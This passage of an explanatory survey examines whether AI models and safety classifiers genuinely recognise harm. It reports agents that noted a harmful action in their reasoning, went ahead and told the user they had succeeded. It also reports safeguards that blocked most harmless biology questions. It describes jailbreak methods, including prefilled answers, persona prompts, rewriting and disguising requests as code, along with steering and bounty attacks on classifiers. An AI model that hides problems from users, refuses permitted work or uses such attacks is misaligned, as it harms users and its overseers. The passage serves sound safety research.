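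The requests are also repetitive. Over 45% of AdvBench's 520 requests are near copies of another request in the set, even by a strict measure of similarity. Only about 11% are unique by a looser measure, compared with nearly 94% of an equally large sample of school maths problems. This makes the 99% scores even less impressive, because when researchers hold back a random fifth of AdvBench for testing, many of the test requests will have a near copy in the training set.

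*Harmful Intent as a Geometrically Recoverable Feature of LLM Residual Streams* (Llorente-Saguer, 2026) describes an even simpler shortcut. Every AdvBench request ended with a full stop and almost no Alpaca request did, so the last character alone separated the two collections almost perfectly. A probe that reads only the last token could easily pick up this difference. Llorente-Saguer removed the punctuation before training any probes.

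In *When Benchmarks Lie* (Fomin, 2026), a classifier given features from a language model's activations identified which of 18 collections a prompt came from 96.6% of the time. Several of the collections are entirely malicious or entirely harmless, so identifying the collection is enough to label their prompts correctly.

Fomin then trained probes on all the collections but one and tested them on the one left out. Performance was measured by AUC, the chance that a randomly chosen harmful prompt scores higher than a randomly chosen harmless one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. For Llama-3.1-8B, the AUC was 0.996 when every collection appeared in training and 0.912 when the tested collection was left out. When HarmBench was left out, the probe caught 42.8% of its prompts.

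The shortcuts proved hard to remove. Deleting the 14 internal features that looked most like shortcuts barely changed the AUC because other features made up for them, so Fomin does not claim that those features caused the drop. Deleting the directions in the activations that best identified the collection made the probes slightly worse on unseen collections. The signals for "comes from this collection" and "is malicious" seem to overlap, so a developer cannot simply delete one and keep the other.

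### Probes that generalise better

Other probes have done much better on unfamiliar text. After removing the punctuation, Llorente-Saguer trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for 12 small models. The probes ranked HarmBench requests above Alpaca ones with an average AUC of about 0.96, although they weren't trained on HarmBench. Smith, Rajamanoharan and colleagues at Google DeepMind also found that simple probes detected harmful intent very well in prompts unlike their training data.

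Part of the disagreement with Wang and colleagues may come from the measure, because AUC ignores where the cutoff lies. A probe could rank every HarmBench request above every harmless one and still score 0% on HarmBench if all the scores fell below the cutoff. That would be a milder fault than being unable to separate harmful requests from harmless ones, although the filter would still let every HarmBench request through. HarmBench also shares much of AdvBench's incriminating vocabulary, so a detector of cue words would transfer well between them.

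A fairer test needs datasets in which the words don't reveal the label. *The Illusion of Intent* reports that removing the most predictive words lowered the AUC from 1.0 to below 0.10. But deleting "bomb" from a request can also delete the harm, and a person might then change their verdict too. It is better to keep the alarming words and use them in both harmful and harmless requests.

Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, trained probes on both the harmless and the harmful questions in XSTest, which pairs questions with similar wording, such as one about killing a Python process and one about killing a person. The probes reached an AUC of 0.88 to 0.93 on types of question left out of training, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73, so the probes had learned something beyond vocabulary. Their lead shrank on OR-Bench,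 another dataset, where they reached 0.67 to 0.84 against 0.64. They also flagged 29% to 42% of OR-Bench's harmless requests that sound harmful, but at most 3% of everyday instructions.

*The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) makes the most demanding comparison, using 450 pairs of requests. The requests in each pair are similar in topic and form, but one is harmful and the other is for legitimate work. For example, one might ask how to spread a piece of malware and the other how to analyse it after a break-in at a company. Schwarz trained probes on AdvBench and Alpaca for five models and tested them on a main set of 70 pairs. The probes caught 94% to 100% of the harmful requests but also blocked 69% to 99% of the harmless ones. The probe on a Llama model blocked 69 of the 70 harmless requests.

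The same probes blocked at most 1.2% of XSTest's harmless questions, far below the 40% to 80% in *False Sense of Security*. They were misled by dangerous topics rather than by the word "kill". The shortcut a probe learns evidently depends on how its developers train it. Within a pair, the probes scored the harmful request higher 83% to 93% of the time, so they had partly learned the right distinction, but differences between topics often outweighed it.

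### The probe's concept and the model's

A probe can learn a shortcut even if the underlying model represents harm well, which is a good objection to treating any of this as evidence about language models.

Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, s for phrasing and m for harm, and the model always got both right. In the training data, every harmful request has s = 3 and m = 1, and every harmless one has s = −3 and m = −1. A common way to build a probe is to subtract the average harmless hidden state from the average harmful one and use the result as the weights. Here that gives

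score = 6s + 2m

The probe classifies every training example correctly, scoring harmful requests at 20 and harmless ones at −20. But a harmful request in harmless phrasing has s = −3 and m = 1, so it scores −16 and the probe passes it, even though m, the model's own number for harm, is correct. If every harmful request in the training data had a harmless partner with the same phrasing, the difference in s between the two classes would disappear, the score would be 2m, and the probe would make no mistakes.

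Schwarz found something close to this in three real models. Probes trained on matched pairs reached an AUC of at least 0.98 on held-out pairs and at least 0.93 on two further sets of pairs, so the hidden states did contain the distinction that the earlier probes missed. The result is slightly less clear-cut than the invented example, because classifiers given only the text also reached 0.865 to 0.955 after training on matched pairs. Language models had drafted the pairs and may have left clues in the wording.

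The earlier failures are therefore evidence of flaws in the probe's concept of harm and in its training data. As with the ellipsoid, the output matches the score, but the score tracks the wrong thing. It remains unclear whether the language model's concept of harm is also wrong.

A successful probe would not settle that either. Llorente-Saguer read the same layer of the same models in two ways and got directions about 73 degrees apart, both of which detected harm well. If a model uses a single direction to detect harm, at least one of these must differ from it.

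Wang and colleagues tried to test the models more directly by asking three of them whether each request was malicious. The models answered correctly 96.5% to 100% of the time, and the team concluded that the models understand harm but the probes fail to use that understanding. They may be right, but the requests came from AdvBench, HarmBench, Alpaca and Dolly, where a classifier based on word counts does nearly as well, so asking the models about the bread example would have been more informative.

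### Chat models without the cue words

Golchin and Wetter ran a harder test on ten chat models, including Gemini 3 Pro and Claude Sonnet 3.7. They rewrote harmful requests to remove the cue words while keeping the intent and the relevant details. Another language model then judged whether each answer was both unsafe and useful in practice. On AdvBench, the average share of requests that got such an answer was about 4% before the rewriting and 88% after it. HarmBench went from about 11% to 79%. The rewriting worked just as well on StrongREJECT, a collection they had not used to design it, where the share also climbed from about 4% to 88%.

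A developer who had tested these models only on the original requests would have greatly overestimated their safety. Golchin and Wetter also conclude that cue words, more than malicious intent, drive the refusals. The evidence for this is weaker, because the rewriting changed more than vocabulary and the missing cue words may explain only part of the rise. The judge also knew the original intent, while the chat model saw only the rewritten request. If a person who saw only that request would have thought it innocent, the model answered because it lacked information, not because it had a wrong concept of harm.

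False alarms avoid this difficulty, because a harmless request contains no hidden intent to miss. *Defenses Against Prompt Attacks Learn Surface Heuristics* (2026) studied models with extra training against prompt injection, in which an attacker hides instructions in text the model processes. Adding a single token common in attacks raised these models' refusal rate on harmless requests by up to 50%. So training meant to make a chat model safer can teach it a shortcut, just as training a probe can.

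However, all of these results concern outputs. A model that answers a rewritten request may have failed to detect the harm, or may have detected it and answered anyway. Telling these apart would require measuring the model's internal judgement separately, for example using the direction in its activations that tracks harmfulness.

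## Chat models that recognise harm and still comply

Researchers can measure whether a chat model internally represents a request as harmful separately from whether it is about to refuse. Under some attacks, the harm signal stays strong while the model complies. This is the best evidence so far for the view that the model's concept of harm is right but the system around it is fragile. Other attacks weaken the signal before the model starts its reply, so they need a different explanation.

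### How to compute a direction and steer along it

A direction in a model's activations is a list of numbers as long as a hidden state. To find one for harm, researchers choose a layer and a token and subtract average hidden states, as with the invented probe in the last section:

v = (harmful average − harmless average) / length of the difference

The division gives v a length of 1. For a new request with hidden state h, the harm signal is either h · v or the cosine of the angle between h and v. A higher value means the request looks more like the harmful group.

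Steering means changing the hidden state while the model runs:

h_new = h + αv

where α sets the strength. Suppose a hidden state had only two numbers, with averages of (4, 5) for harmful requests and (1, 1) for harmless ones. The difference is (3, 4), its length is 5, and v is (0.6, 0.8). A harmless request at (1, 1) has a signal of 1.4. Steering it with α = 5 moves it to (4, 5), where harmful requests typically lie. Researchers can also delete the direction by subtracting (h · v)v, which leaves a signal of zero. If the model's answers change in the expected way, the direction affects what the model does.

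*HARC* recounts how Arditi and colleagues used this method in 2024. When they deleted one direction, which they called the refusal direction, models stopped refusing harmful requests. When they added it, models refused harmless ones. But they had computed the direction by comparing harmful requests with harmless ones. Because a safety-trained model refuses most harmful requests and accepts most harmless ones, the comparison could not distinguish a signal that a request is harmful from a signal that the model will refuse it.

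### Harm at the end of the instruction, refusal at the end of the prompt

Zhao, Huang and colleagues (2025), in *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately*, distinguished harmfulness from refusal by examining two tokens. The software around a chat model adds a few marker tokens after the user's message to show that the user's turn has ended. Without those markers, the models refused harmful instructions less often, which suggested that the refusal forms at the markers, after the model has read the whole instruction. The team therefore compared the hidden state at the last token of the instruction with the one at the last token of the full prompt.

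The model's mistakes are informative because in all other cases it refuses harmful instructions and accepts harmless ones. The team averaged the hidden states of refused harmful instructions and, separately, those of accepted harmless instructions, then checked which average the mistakes were closer to. None of the instructions used a jailbreak. At the end of the instruction, harmful instructions that the model accepted were closer to the harmful average, and harmless instructions that it refused were closer to the harmless average. At the end of the prompt, each mistake was instead closer to the average for instructions that had received the same response.

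*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* raises another possible explanation for this pattern. The model's judgement of the harmful instruction might change from harmful to harmless between the two tokens. Both positions would then track the model's judgement of harm, and the model would comply because that judgement had become wrong.

The team computed a harmfulness direction at the end of the instruction and a refusal direction at the end of the prompt. In Llama 2 the two are nearly at right angles, with a cosine of about 0.1. Steering a harmless request along either direction makes the model refuse, so counting refusals would not show what each one does. The team instead added a question to each request, asking whether it could cause harm, and told the model to answer "Certainly" if it could and "No" otherwise. They call this the reply inversion task because a model that judges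 the request harmful now has to answer affirmatively.

Without steering, the model answered "No" about a request to make a cake. Steering along the harmfulness direction changed such answers to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction mostly left them unchanged.

Steering along the harmfulness direction can't simply be pushing the model towards negative or agreeable words, because it produces a refusal when the request stands alone and a "Certainly" when the question follows it. The result for the refusal direction is weaker evidence, because "No" is also a typical word of refusal. The answer about the cake would stay at "No" whether the steering left the judgement alone or just made that word more likely. Zhao and colleagues' conference slides report a second half of the test. Asked about a request to make a bomb, the model says "Certainly", and steering along the refusal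 direction changes that to "No". If the refusal direction made requests seem more harmful, the answer should have stayed at "Certainly". The direction apparently produces refusing words, even when they give the wrong answer.

A reader commenting on *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* argued that saying "No" to a question is an answer, whereas a real refusal would decline to answer. The team replied that the refusal direction may indeed work in a shallow way, by eliciting refusal words, and that it is unclear whether models represent the idea of declining at all.

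### The harm signal under attack and retraining

Zhao and colleagues measured a refusal signal and a harm signal on jailbreak prompts. The refusal signal was low overall, but the harm signal was still high for some kinds of jailbreak. They claim only that certain methods work by reducing the refusal signal without reversing the model's judgement that the prompt is harmful.

They also studied models that had been deliberately retrained to accept harmful instructions. The retraining made the models comply but left their harm signal largely unchanged. This resembles the hardware shop's filter, whose harm score stayed high throughout. The result suggests that such retraining mostly affects how a model acts on its judgement of harm, which may be why the retraining is so easy.

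If the signal survives, it can serve as a detector. The team's Latent Guard compares a request's hidden state at the end of the instruction with the harmful and harmless averages and picks the closer one. The team tested it on prompts that had jailbroken the model. On persuasion prompts, which wrap a request in reasons for granting it, Latent Guard was right 75% of the time with the model Qwen2, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3, a separate classifier that Meta trained to flag unsafe text. Latent Guard was also good at recognising harmless requests that the model had wrongly refused, so its score on the attacks did not come from flagging everything.

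It did best on persuasion prompts, and the two detectors performed more similarly on other kinds of attack. In roughly a quarter of the persuasion prompts that worked, the hidden state was closer to the harmless average, so the harm signal in those cases does not support the implementation reading.

### Supplying the start of the answer

The clearest case is an attack in which the attacker writes the opening words of the model's answer and the model continues from there. Kwon (2026), in *Breaking Refusal in the First Half*, points out that this attack cannot change the harm signal in the prompt, because a language model processes text from left to right and the answer cannot alter hidden states already computed for the request. Kwon therefore only had to measure the signal's strength on requests that the model went on to answer.

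In Qwen2.5-1.5B, a small model, the attack cut refusals of harmful requests from 100% to 3%. On a scale from 0 to 1, a probe gave an average score of 0.975 to the harmful requests that the model answered and 0.055 to harmless requests. Three other small models behaved similarly. In a model with 14 billion parameters, refusals fell from 100% to 15%.

Kwon tested whether the model uses this harm signal by weakening the attack until the model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29. A stronger signal was only moderately associated with refusal (AUC 0.63 to 0.72, depending on the layer). Kwon then added the harmfulness direction to the hidden states of the answer, which raised refusals to 48%, compared with 14% for random changes of the same size. Adding it to only the first half of a short stretch at the start of the answer worked as well as adding it to the whole stretch, while adding it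 to only the second half brought back just 6%. The harm signal can therefore trigger a refusal, but it has to act early in the answer, where the attacker has already filled in the text.

When Kwon blocked the model from attending to the supplied opening, harmful continuations became much rarer, and the same happened in a model that had never had safety training. Both models seem to have a general tendency to continue a text the way it began, so the attack may not be defeating a safety mechanism in particular.

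*Knowing without Acting* (2026) disabled the attention heads (components that pass information between tokens) that carry refusal, then amplified the model's recognition of harm by a factor of up to 20. Refusals did not increase. In intact models, the link between recognition and refusal varied by model. When steering towards recognition made Qwen2.5 and Mistral treat a request as harmful, they refused in over 93% of cases. Llama 3.1 seldom refused in such cases and usually answered with a warning.

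### Recognising harm when asked

The gap also appears outside jailbreaks. *SafeDepth* (2026) studies models that vary how much computation each token receives. For 62 of 200 harmful prompts, an internal measure at layer 20 already marked the prompt as dangerous, but the model still gave a harmful answer. In two cases that the paper examines closely, a probe at layer 16 strongly identified the prompt as harmful, and a single later decision about which computation to run reversed the outcome.

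*SEAM* (2026) tested agents that operate websites on a user's behalf. Each harmful task had a harmless twin, so agents were less likely to identify the harmful one from alarming vocabulary alone. Researchers showed an agent the pages from a task and asked whether to go ahead. Agents that reasoned before answering said to stop on 90% to 97% of the harmful tasks and 9% to 15% of the twins. Yet the same models confirmed harmful actions when they carried out the tasks. Some noted the problem in their reasoning, confirmed anyway, and reported success without telling the user about the problem.

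This looks like a very clear case of knowing and acting anyway, but a further measurement complicates it. At the moment of confirming, agents said to stop in only 29% to 45% of harmful tasks when the decisive fact about the person affected was on the screen in front of them. When they had read that fact several screens earlier, in an email, the share fell to between 2% and 14%. So in many of these failures the agent had probably not formed the judgement by the time it acted. It was able to form it, as GPT-3 was with the exploding eyes when Pope's prompt led it through the passage. That still counts against a wrong concept of harm, but the broken step comes before the judgement instead of after it. (Whether an agent that does form the judgement and acts anyway has bad values is a separate matter from whether its concept is right.)

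### Attacks that weaken the harm signal

The main evidence on the other side began with Ball, Kreuter and Panickssery's *Understanding Jailbreak Success*, a 2024 preprint published in 2026. They collected 26 kinds of jailbreak and 352 harmful prompts, and measured the harm signal with and without the jailbreak. In most of their models, the signal at the end of the instruction was lower with every successful kind of jailbreak they compared. The drop was largest in Vicuna 13B and much smaller in MPT 7B.

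When an attack lowers the signal and the model complies, the drop may not be the cause. Attacks that bury the request among unrelated writing tasks lowered the signal most but were not the most successful. An attack that gives the model an evil persona succeeded about 96% of the time on Qwen 14B with a fairly small drop.

In a steering experiment, Ball and colleagues computed a jailbreak vector for each kind of jailbreak, which is the average change in the hidden state when the jailbreak is added to a request. They subtracted this vector while the model processed attacks of other kinds that had previously worked. In Vicuna 13B, only about 2% of those attacks still succeeded. When they removed the harmfulness direction from the jailbreak vectors before subtracting them, 48% succeeded. With a random vector of the same size, 66% succeeded. Most of the vectors' effect in restoring refusals in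 this model therefore came from the part that restores the harm signal. In MPT 7B the harm component hardly mattered, since removing it raised the success rate only from 5% to 7%.

These results seem to contradict those of Zhao and colleagues, perhaps partly because the two teams measured at different positions. In the 2024 version of their paper, Ball and colleagues explain that their last instruction token is the marker that closes the user's turn. According to Zhao and colleagues, refusal begins to form there, so some of what Ball and colleagues call harm may be refusal. Ball and colleagues knew of this problem and repeated the measurement with an average over all the tokens in the prompt. The harm signal still fell, though by less in every model except MPT 7B. To check that their direction concerns harm, they showed that adding it makes models refuse harmless questions, but adding the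 refusal direction would do the same.

Probes give conflicting results too. In *JailbreakScope*, He, Wang and colleagues tested seven attack strategies on five models and found that successful attacks moved the models' internal representations of harmful requests towards those of harmless ones. *Quantifying Large Language Model Attacks Through the Lens of Model Cognition* reports that probes can still read features linked to harmful prompts, with up to 99% accuracy, even when the model complies. Neither result is decisive, because a probe trained on plain requests can wrongly label an unusual prompt as either harmful or harmless.

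The attacks probably differ in how they work. In *What Features in Prompts Jailbreak LLMs?*, Kirch, Weisser and colleagues (2025) applied 35 attack methods to 300 harmful prompts and trained probes to predict which attempts would succeed. The probes were right 70% to over 80% of the time on kinds of attack they had seen in training, but often did worse than guessing on a kind left out of training. This is compatible with Ball and colleagues' finding that vectors from one attack help against others, because pushing the model back towards refusal may work whatever caused it to comply.

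*Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) found that one refusal direction works across languages, but that in many of them models separate harmful from harmless prompts poorly. A model might answer a harmful request in such a language because it never clearly recognised the harm. The paper measured this separation at the layer where refusal is strongest, so an earlier layer might separate the prompts better.

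### A map of harm and refusal

*HARC*, from July 2026, plotted harm on one axis and refusal on the other and measured where different kinds of successful attack fall. In Llama-3.1-8B, plain harmful requests score high on both and harmless ones score low on both. The attacks land in three separate places:

- Persona attacks, which ask the model to play a character without rules, keep the harm signal and suppress refusal.
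- Attacks in which another model repeatedly rewrites the request lose the harm signal but keep the refusal signal.
- Attacks that disguise the request as a programming task lose both signals and land close to harmless prompts.

Persona attacks fit well with the view that the model has the right concept of harm but the system around it is fragile. The result for rewriting attacks is odd, because the refusal direction is active and the model still complies. Either this direction is a poorer guide to the model's decision than its name suggests, or a later step overrides it.

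*HARC* also tracked the signals while the model was answering. The harm signal came back strongly as the model wrote harmful material under persona and rewriting attacks, but only weakly under code attacks. A rewritten request may hide its purpose so well that a person reading it would also see nothing wrong. In that case the model lacks the information it needs at the start, but the harmful answer then supplies it. If the model registers the harm at that point and keeps writing, that is a second, different failure at a later step.

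### Training harm and refusal to rise together

If the trouble lies between recognising harm and refusing, strengthening that link should help. *HARC* tests this by fine-tuning models with an extra loss. Let p_harm be the cosine between the harmfulness direction and the hidden state at the end of the instruction, and p_ref the cosine between the refusal direction and the hidden state at the end of the prompt. For a harmful request, the loss is

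max(0, m − p_harm) + max(0, m − p_ref)

where m is a target level. If m were 0.5 and a request scored 0.6 for harm and 0.1 for refusal, the loss would be 0 + 0.4, so training would raise refusal and leave harm alone. For harmless requests the loss penalises any positive value of either signal. The same terms apply to the first 32 tokens of the answer, using directions computed there. Two further terms train explicit refusals of harmful requests and keep the model's ordinary answers close to what they were.

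The table gives the share of attacks that succeeded before and after this training.

| Kind of attack | Llama-3.1-8B before | After | Qwen-2.5-7B before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Persuasion | 65.5% | 1.0% | 72.8% | 4.0% |
| Repeated rewriting | 47.0% | 6.0% | 74.8% | 14.0% |
| Nested fiction | 24.5% | 1.0% | 63.7% | 1.0% |
| Request disguised as code | 35.0% | 29.0% | 41.7% | 34.0% |

*HARC* reduced refusals of XSTest's harmless questions with alarming words from 10.9% to 3.5% in Llama and from 9.1% to 2.6% in Qwen, and it hardly changed average scores on tests of general ability. Ordinary fine-tuning on the same data also lowered the average attack success rate in Llama, to 15.7% compared with 9.2% for *HARC*, but it more than doubled refusals of the harmless questions, to 23.9%.

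The most interesting result is the exception in the last row, code attacks. These attacks left almost no harm signal in these models, so the training had little to connect to refusal, and the attacks kept working. This is what we would expect if the method repairs the link between recognising harm and refusing, instead of teaching the model what harm is. In the much larger Llama-3.1-70B, the same training cut the success rate of code attacks from 68.8% to 24.2%.

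The success against rewriting is harder to interpret. Rewritten requests scored low for harm before training, but afterwards they scored high for both harm and refusal. The loss pushes up both signals on harmful requests, so training may have changed the model's judgement of harm as well as its tendency to refuse. Someone with access to the weights can undo the repair with about 160 harmful examples, and *HARC* did not test attackers who know how the defence works.

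### From a direction to a concept

A direction that separates harmful prompts from harmless ones may reflect only how the two sets are worded, as many probes did. All of the above relies on the harmfulness direction reflecting the model's judgement instead.

In *Harmfulness Directions in Olmo*, Maruyama and Pace computed harmfulness directions at 39 stages in the training of Olmo 3 7B, a language model whose training history is public. Near the start, when the weights were still close to random, the directions already separated harmful prompts from harmless ones with an AUC of about 0.9. A model that has learned almost nothing has no concept of harm, so the separation must have come from particular words. When the researchers had the test prompts rewritten in different vocabulary, the AUC was only 0.6 to 0.8 at first and rose as training went on. The trained model had learned something beyond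 the words, which the usual test, without the reworded prompts, could not have shown.

The experiments in this area differ a good deal in how well they guard against this.

| Work | Source of the harmless examples | Protection against shortcuts in wording |
|---|---|---|
| Ball and colleagues | Each harmful question, rewritten to be harmless with most words and the sentence structure kept | Good for grammar, weaker for single alarming words |
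| *HARC* | A separate collection of ordinary conversations | None when computing the prompt directions |
| Kwon | Alpaca's everyday instructions | None in training, but later tests varied harm and alarming words separately |
| *SEAM* | A harmless twin of each task | Good, and it asks the model in words instead of using a direction |

In Kwon's later tests, the probe's signal was related to harm but still tied to one style of writing. The probe gave XSTest's harmless questions an average score of 0.21, so the word "kill" alone did not trigger it. But it gave XSTest's harmful questions only 0.49, compared with 0.97 for harmful requests phrased like its training data. Adding more varied harmful examples to the training data raised false alarms on the harmless questions from 12% to 64%.

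Grouping instructions by hidden state, as in Zhao's first experiment, does not by itself separate harm from phrasing, because the harmful instructions a model accepts may be phrased like those it refuses. Steering is better evidence, since a direction that encodes only punctuation or sentence length should not change what the model says about harm. But steering does not prove that the direction encodes only harm. If the direction is three parts phrasing and one part harm, like the invented probe in the last section, steering along it still adds some of the harm component and may still flip the model's verdict.

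Some doubt whether the refusal direction represents harm at all. Refusals and helpful answers differ in grammar as well as purpose, since "I am not able to assist" describes the speaker and "Here are the steps" gives instructions. In 2026 one researcher computed a direction from pairs of such phrases in nine language models, then tested it on 80 short sentences, each a command or a statement and either harmful or innocent. Whether a sentence was a command accounted for about eight times as much of the variation in scores as whether it was harmful. In most cases the innocent version scored higher than the harmful one.

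This is a fair warning against assuming that a direction represents what its label names. It is weaker as an objection to Zhao's results, because that direction came from phrases in answers, while Zhao and colleagues and *HARC* computed theirs from requests. A plain statement also asks for nothing that could be refused, so a refusal signal should treat it differently from a command. It is more troubling that a direction computed only from matched harmful and innocent commands also varied mainly with grammar. The model may represent harm across several directions, or in patterns that no single direction captures.

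Maruyama and Pace likewise found that the directions for violence and financial crime lie fairly close together, while the direction for privacy violations lies well away from both. *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* also reports that harmfulness directions vary between categories of risk, whereas refusal directions are more consistent. This variation is not alarming, because people's concept of harm also covers very different things, but it means that a low reading on one direction does not show that the model has missed the harm. A direction computed from plainly worded requests for violence might be unsuited to detecting a fraud disguised as code, and *HARC* suggests including such attacks when computing the directions.

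A direction that passed all these tests would show only that the model has an internal boundary that matches the labels in the collections tested. The ellipsoid matched the sphere on 20 million random points, even though the two shapes differ. To learn whether the model's boundary follows the human one, researchers would have to search for requests on which the harm signal and people's considered judgement disagree, as Reznik and colleagues did with pictures.

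### Which attacks support which reading

Attacks that supply the start of the answer most strongly support the implementation reading. The harm signal is high, the attack cannot have changed it, and putting it back into the answer restores many refusals. Retraining a model to comply also supports this reading, since the signal largely survives. So do persona attacks, at least in Llama-3.1-8B, and most successful persuasion attacks on Qwen2. The model's concept of harm may still be flawed elsewhere, but that is not why these attacks succeeded.

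Attacks that repeatedly rewrite a request give mixed evidence. The harm signal is absent when the model reads the rewritten request, which could mean that the model's concept of harm is wrong or that the request hides too much. The signal then returns while the model is answering, but it doesn't stop the answer.

Attacks that disguise a request as code, and perhaps those in languages the model handles poorly, do not fit the implementation reading, because the model's measured judgement of harm is already wrong. They also give little support to the wrong-concept reading, because the same models recognise the harm when an equivalent request comes in plain English, which usually indicates a comprehension failure. Plainly worded requests that a model understands and still misjudges would be better evidence of a wrong concept, but jailbreak research seldom looks for them.

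## Deployed classifiers for weapons-related requests

Some AI companies supplement the chat model's own refusals with separate classifiers that read the conversation and cut it off when it turns to a few very dangerous subjects, mainly chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, has described its classifiers in two papers. These classifiers are useful to compare with Redwood's injury filter because Anthropic first wrote down what should count as harmful and then produced the training examples from that text, whereas Redwood relied on human labellers.

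### From written rules to a classifier

Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2025) call the written text a constitution in *Constitutional Classifiers*. It lists permitted and forbidden categories of content in plain language. For chemical weapons, the permitted list includes explaining high-school chemistry and the properties of household chemicals, and the forbidden list includes acquiring and purifying restricted chemicals. The permitted list is meant to stop the classifier from treating the whole subject as forbidden, as Schwarz's probes tended to do.

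A language model not trained to refuse then writes questions across all the categories, along with harmful and harmless answers to them. Another model removes any refusals. The team creates more examples by translating these, paraphrasing them and inserting them into known jailbreaks, and has a model invent new attacks from descriptions of old ones. They also add a large amount of harmless text from contractors. Finally, they train one language model to classify questions and another to classify answers.

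The answer classifier has to work while the chat model is still writing. After each token it estimates the probability that the whole answer will turn out to be harmful, and the system stops the answer once the estimate passes a threshold. In one version of the training, the estimate after t tokens is the highest score so far:

p_t = max(s₁, s₂, …, s_t)

If the scores for four tokens are 0.1, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.2, the estimates are 0.1, 0.7, 0.7 and 0.7. This matches how the system behaves in use, because it cannot take back a decision to stop.

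The concept of harm therefore reaches the classifier in stages. Anthropic chooses the categories, a language model interprets them when it writes the examples, and the classifier learns from those examples. If the language model misreads a rule, the classifier will learn the same mistake, and a test set made in the same way will not reveal it.

### What the first version withstood

Sharma and colleagues mainly wanted to stop universal jailbreaks, methods that reliably get detailed answers to most of the forbidden questions in a subject. Someone without scientific training would need correct answers at many separate steps to build a weapon, so one lucky answer would not be enough.

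They invited 405 people to attack a prototype and offered up to $15,000 for a universal jailbreak. In more than 3,000 hours, nobody got answers to all ten forbidden questions with even half the detail that an unprotected model gives, although some people extracted harmful information. The prototype refused many more requests than later versions. A more practical version, which covered only chemical weapons, blocked over 95% of jailbreak attempts it had not been trained on, compared with 14% for the chat model alone. It raised the refusal rate for real users' requests by 0.38 percentage points and used 23.7% more computing power.

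A fault in the surrounding software made one submission look at first like a universal jailbreak. After the classifier had flagged an answer as harmful, the software still let up to 128 more tokens reach the user. Like the hardware shop's filter, this is a clear implementation failure.

### Reading the question and the answer together

Further testing exposed a weakness in the design. One classifier checked only the question and the other only the answer, so attackers could split harmful content into harmless-looking pieces or disguise it in ways that neither classifier detected. Sharma and colleagues had anticipated part of this and trained the question classifier to block attempts to set up a code, but some attempts got through.

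Such attacks also make the chat model less useful to the attacker. *Constitutional Classifiers++* reports that Claude Opus 4 answered 74.2% of a set of hard science questions correctly in normal use, 49% under one attack and 32.3% under another. The gap between the two attacks is worrying because it suggests that attackers could find others that reduce the model's accuracy less.

Anthropic's remedy was an exchange classifier, which evaluates the answer together with the question. To save money, the company next built a cascade, in which a cheap classifier screens all traffic and passes about a tenth of it to a more accurate one. The final system replaces the cheap classifier with a probe on the chat model's activations. The probe passes about 5.5% of traffic to a separate classifier, and the system combines their scores.

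In the table, a serious vulnerability is an attack that got the model to answer more than five of eight forbidden questions, each with at least half the detail an unprotected model gives.

| System | Serious vulnerabilities | Attack queries | Refusals in real traffic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question and answer classifiers | 13 | 695,000 | 0.073% |
| Exchange classifier | 2 | 226,000 | 0.038% |
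| Cascade | 5 | 569,000 | 0.036% |
| Final system | 1 | 198,000 | 0.050% |

The exchange classifier roughly halved the rate of serious vulnerabilities, but the counts are small. If both designs had been equally easy to break, chance alone would have given the exchange classifier two or fewer of the 15 vulnerabilities about a quarter of the time. Finding an attack that got answers to all eight questions also took longer on the exchange classifier. The only such attack took 100 hours of work, while the four on the older design took an average of 27 hours.

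In about 1,700 hours and 198,000 queries, attackers found one serious vulnerability in the final system but no universal jailbreak. The single vulnerability is little evidence of an improvement over the cascade, since the same number of queries at the cascade's rate would have produced 1.7 on average. The bounty programme had found no fully universal jailbreak for the cascade either, but according to a footnote, experts outside the programme found some with a lot of effort and automated tools.

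### How much of this was missing information?

A person who saw only a disguised answer would often have let it through too. Those failures result from missing information, so they are not evidence that the classifier has a wrong concept of harm.

That explanation covers only some of the failures, and others look more like failures of comprehension. *Constitutional Classifiers++* notes that a reader can decode many disguised answers without seeing the question, so a classifier that passed such an answer had misread it. When attackers split up a request, the question classifier still received all the pieces, and a patient reader could have put them together.

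The exchange classifier comes close to a direct test because Anthropic reused the old question classifier without training it for the new task. Its weights, and whatever concept of harm they contained, did not change. Refusals of real traffic also fell, from 0.073% to 0.038%. A stricter threshold would have caught more attacks but caused more false alarms, whereas extra context can reduce both missed attacks and false alarms.

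However, this comparison does not isolate the effect of the added context, because the new design also used a larger, more capable language model to assess the answers. The two systems also protected different chat models, though Anthropic doubts that this mattered much.

Some attacks still worked after the classifier could read the whole exchange. Anthropic does not describe them, so outsiders cannot tell whether the classifier misread them, lacked some further fact or had the wrong concept. The classifier will often lack reliable evidence of who is asking, which matters because a question about a dangerous virus may be proper from a vaccine researcher and alarming from someone else.

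When Anthropic tested the probe on about 7,000 exchanges from earlier attacks, its scores matched those of a separate classifier less closely than two separate classifiers matched each other. Combining the probe with a separate classifier let fewer attacks through than either did alone. Because all of them had learned from much the same examples, many of their errors must be specific to one classifier rather than caused by the shared training data. The tests could not detect an error in the constitution itself, because that would affect every classifier's training in the same way.

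### Harmless questions that the safeguards block

False alarms are useful evidence here because the prompts that cause them aren't disguised. SecureBio evaluates AI models for biological risks, and its *Longitudinal Tracking of BioTIER Performance* (2026) describes regular tests with 542 biology prompts that experts wrote and sorted by risk. With its safeguards on, Claude Opus 5.5 refused about 99% of the hazardous prompts. But on October 29, 2026, it answered only 37.3% of the prompts that SecureBio thinks everyone should be able to ask, and a week later it answered 56.7%.

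A classifier that blocks nearly all dangerous biology and most of the harmless biology close to it may have learned something like "advanced biology". Or it may have a good concept of harm and a very cautious threshold, as Redwood's filter did. The change in early November slightly favours the second explanation. SecureBio traced the change to blocks by the surrounding system, and refusals of hazardous prompts barely moved. If Anthropic only relaxed a threshold, the classifier must already have scored many of the harmless prompts below nearly all the hazardous ones. But Anthropic may instead have retrained the classifier, which could have improved its concept.

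These figures are compatible with a refusal rate of 0.05% in real traffic, though that rate comes from an earlier system. If one in 1,000 requests concerned this sort of biology and the classifier blocked half of those, it would refuse only 0.05% of all requests, but biologists would still find it very obstructive.

### What it costs to break different models

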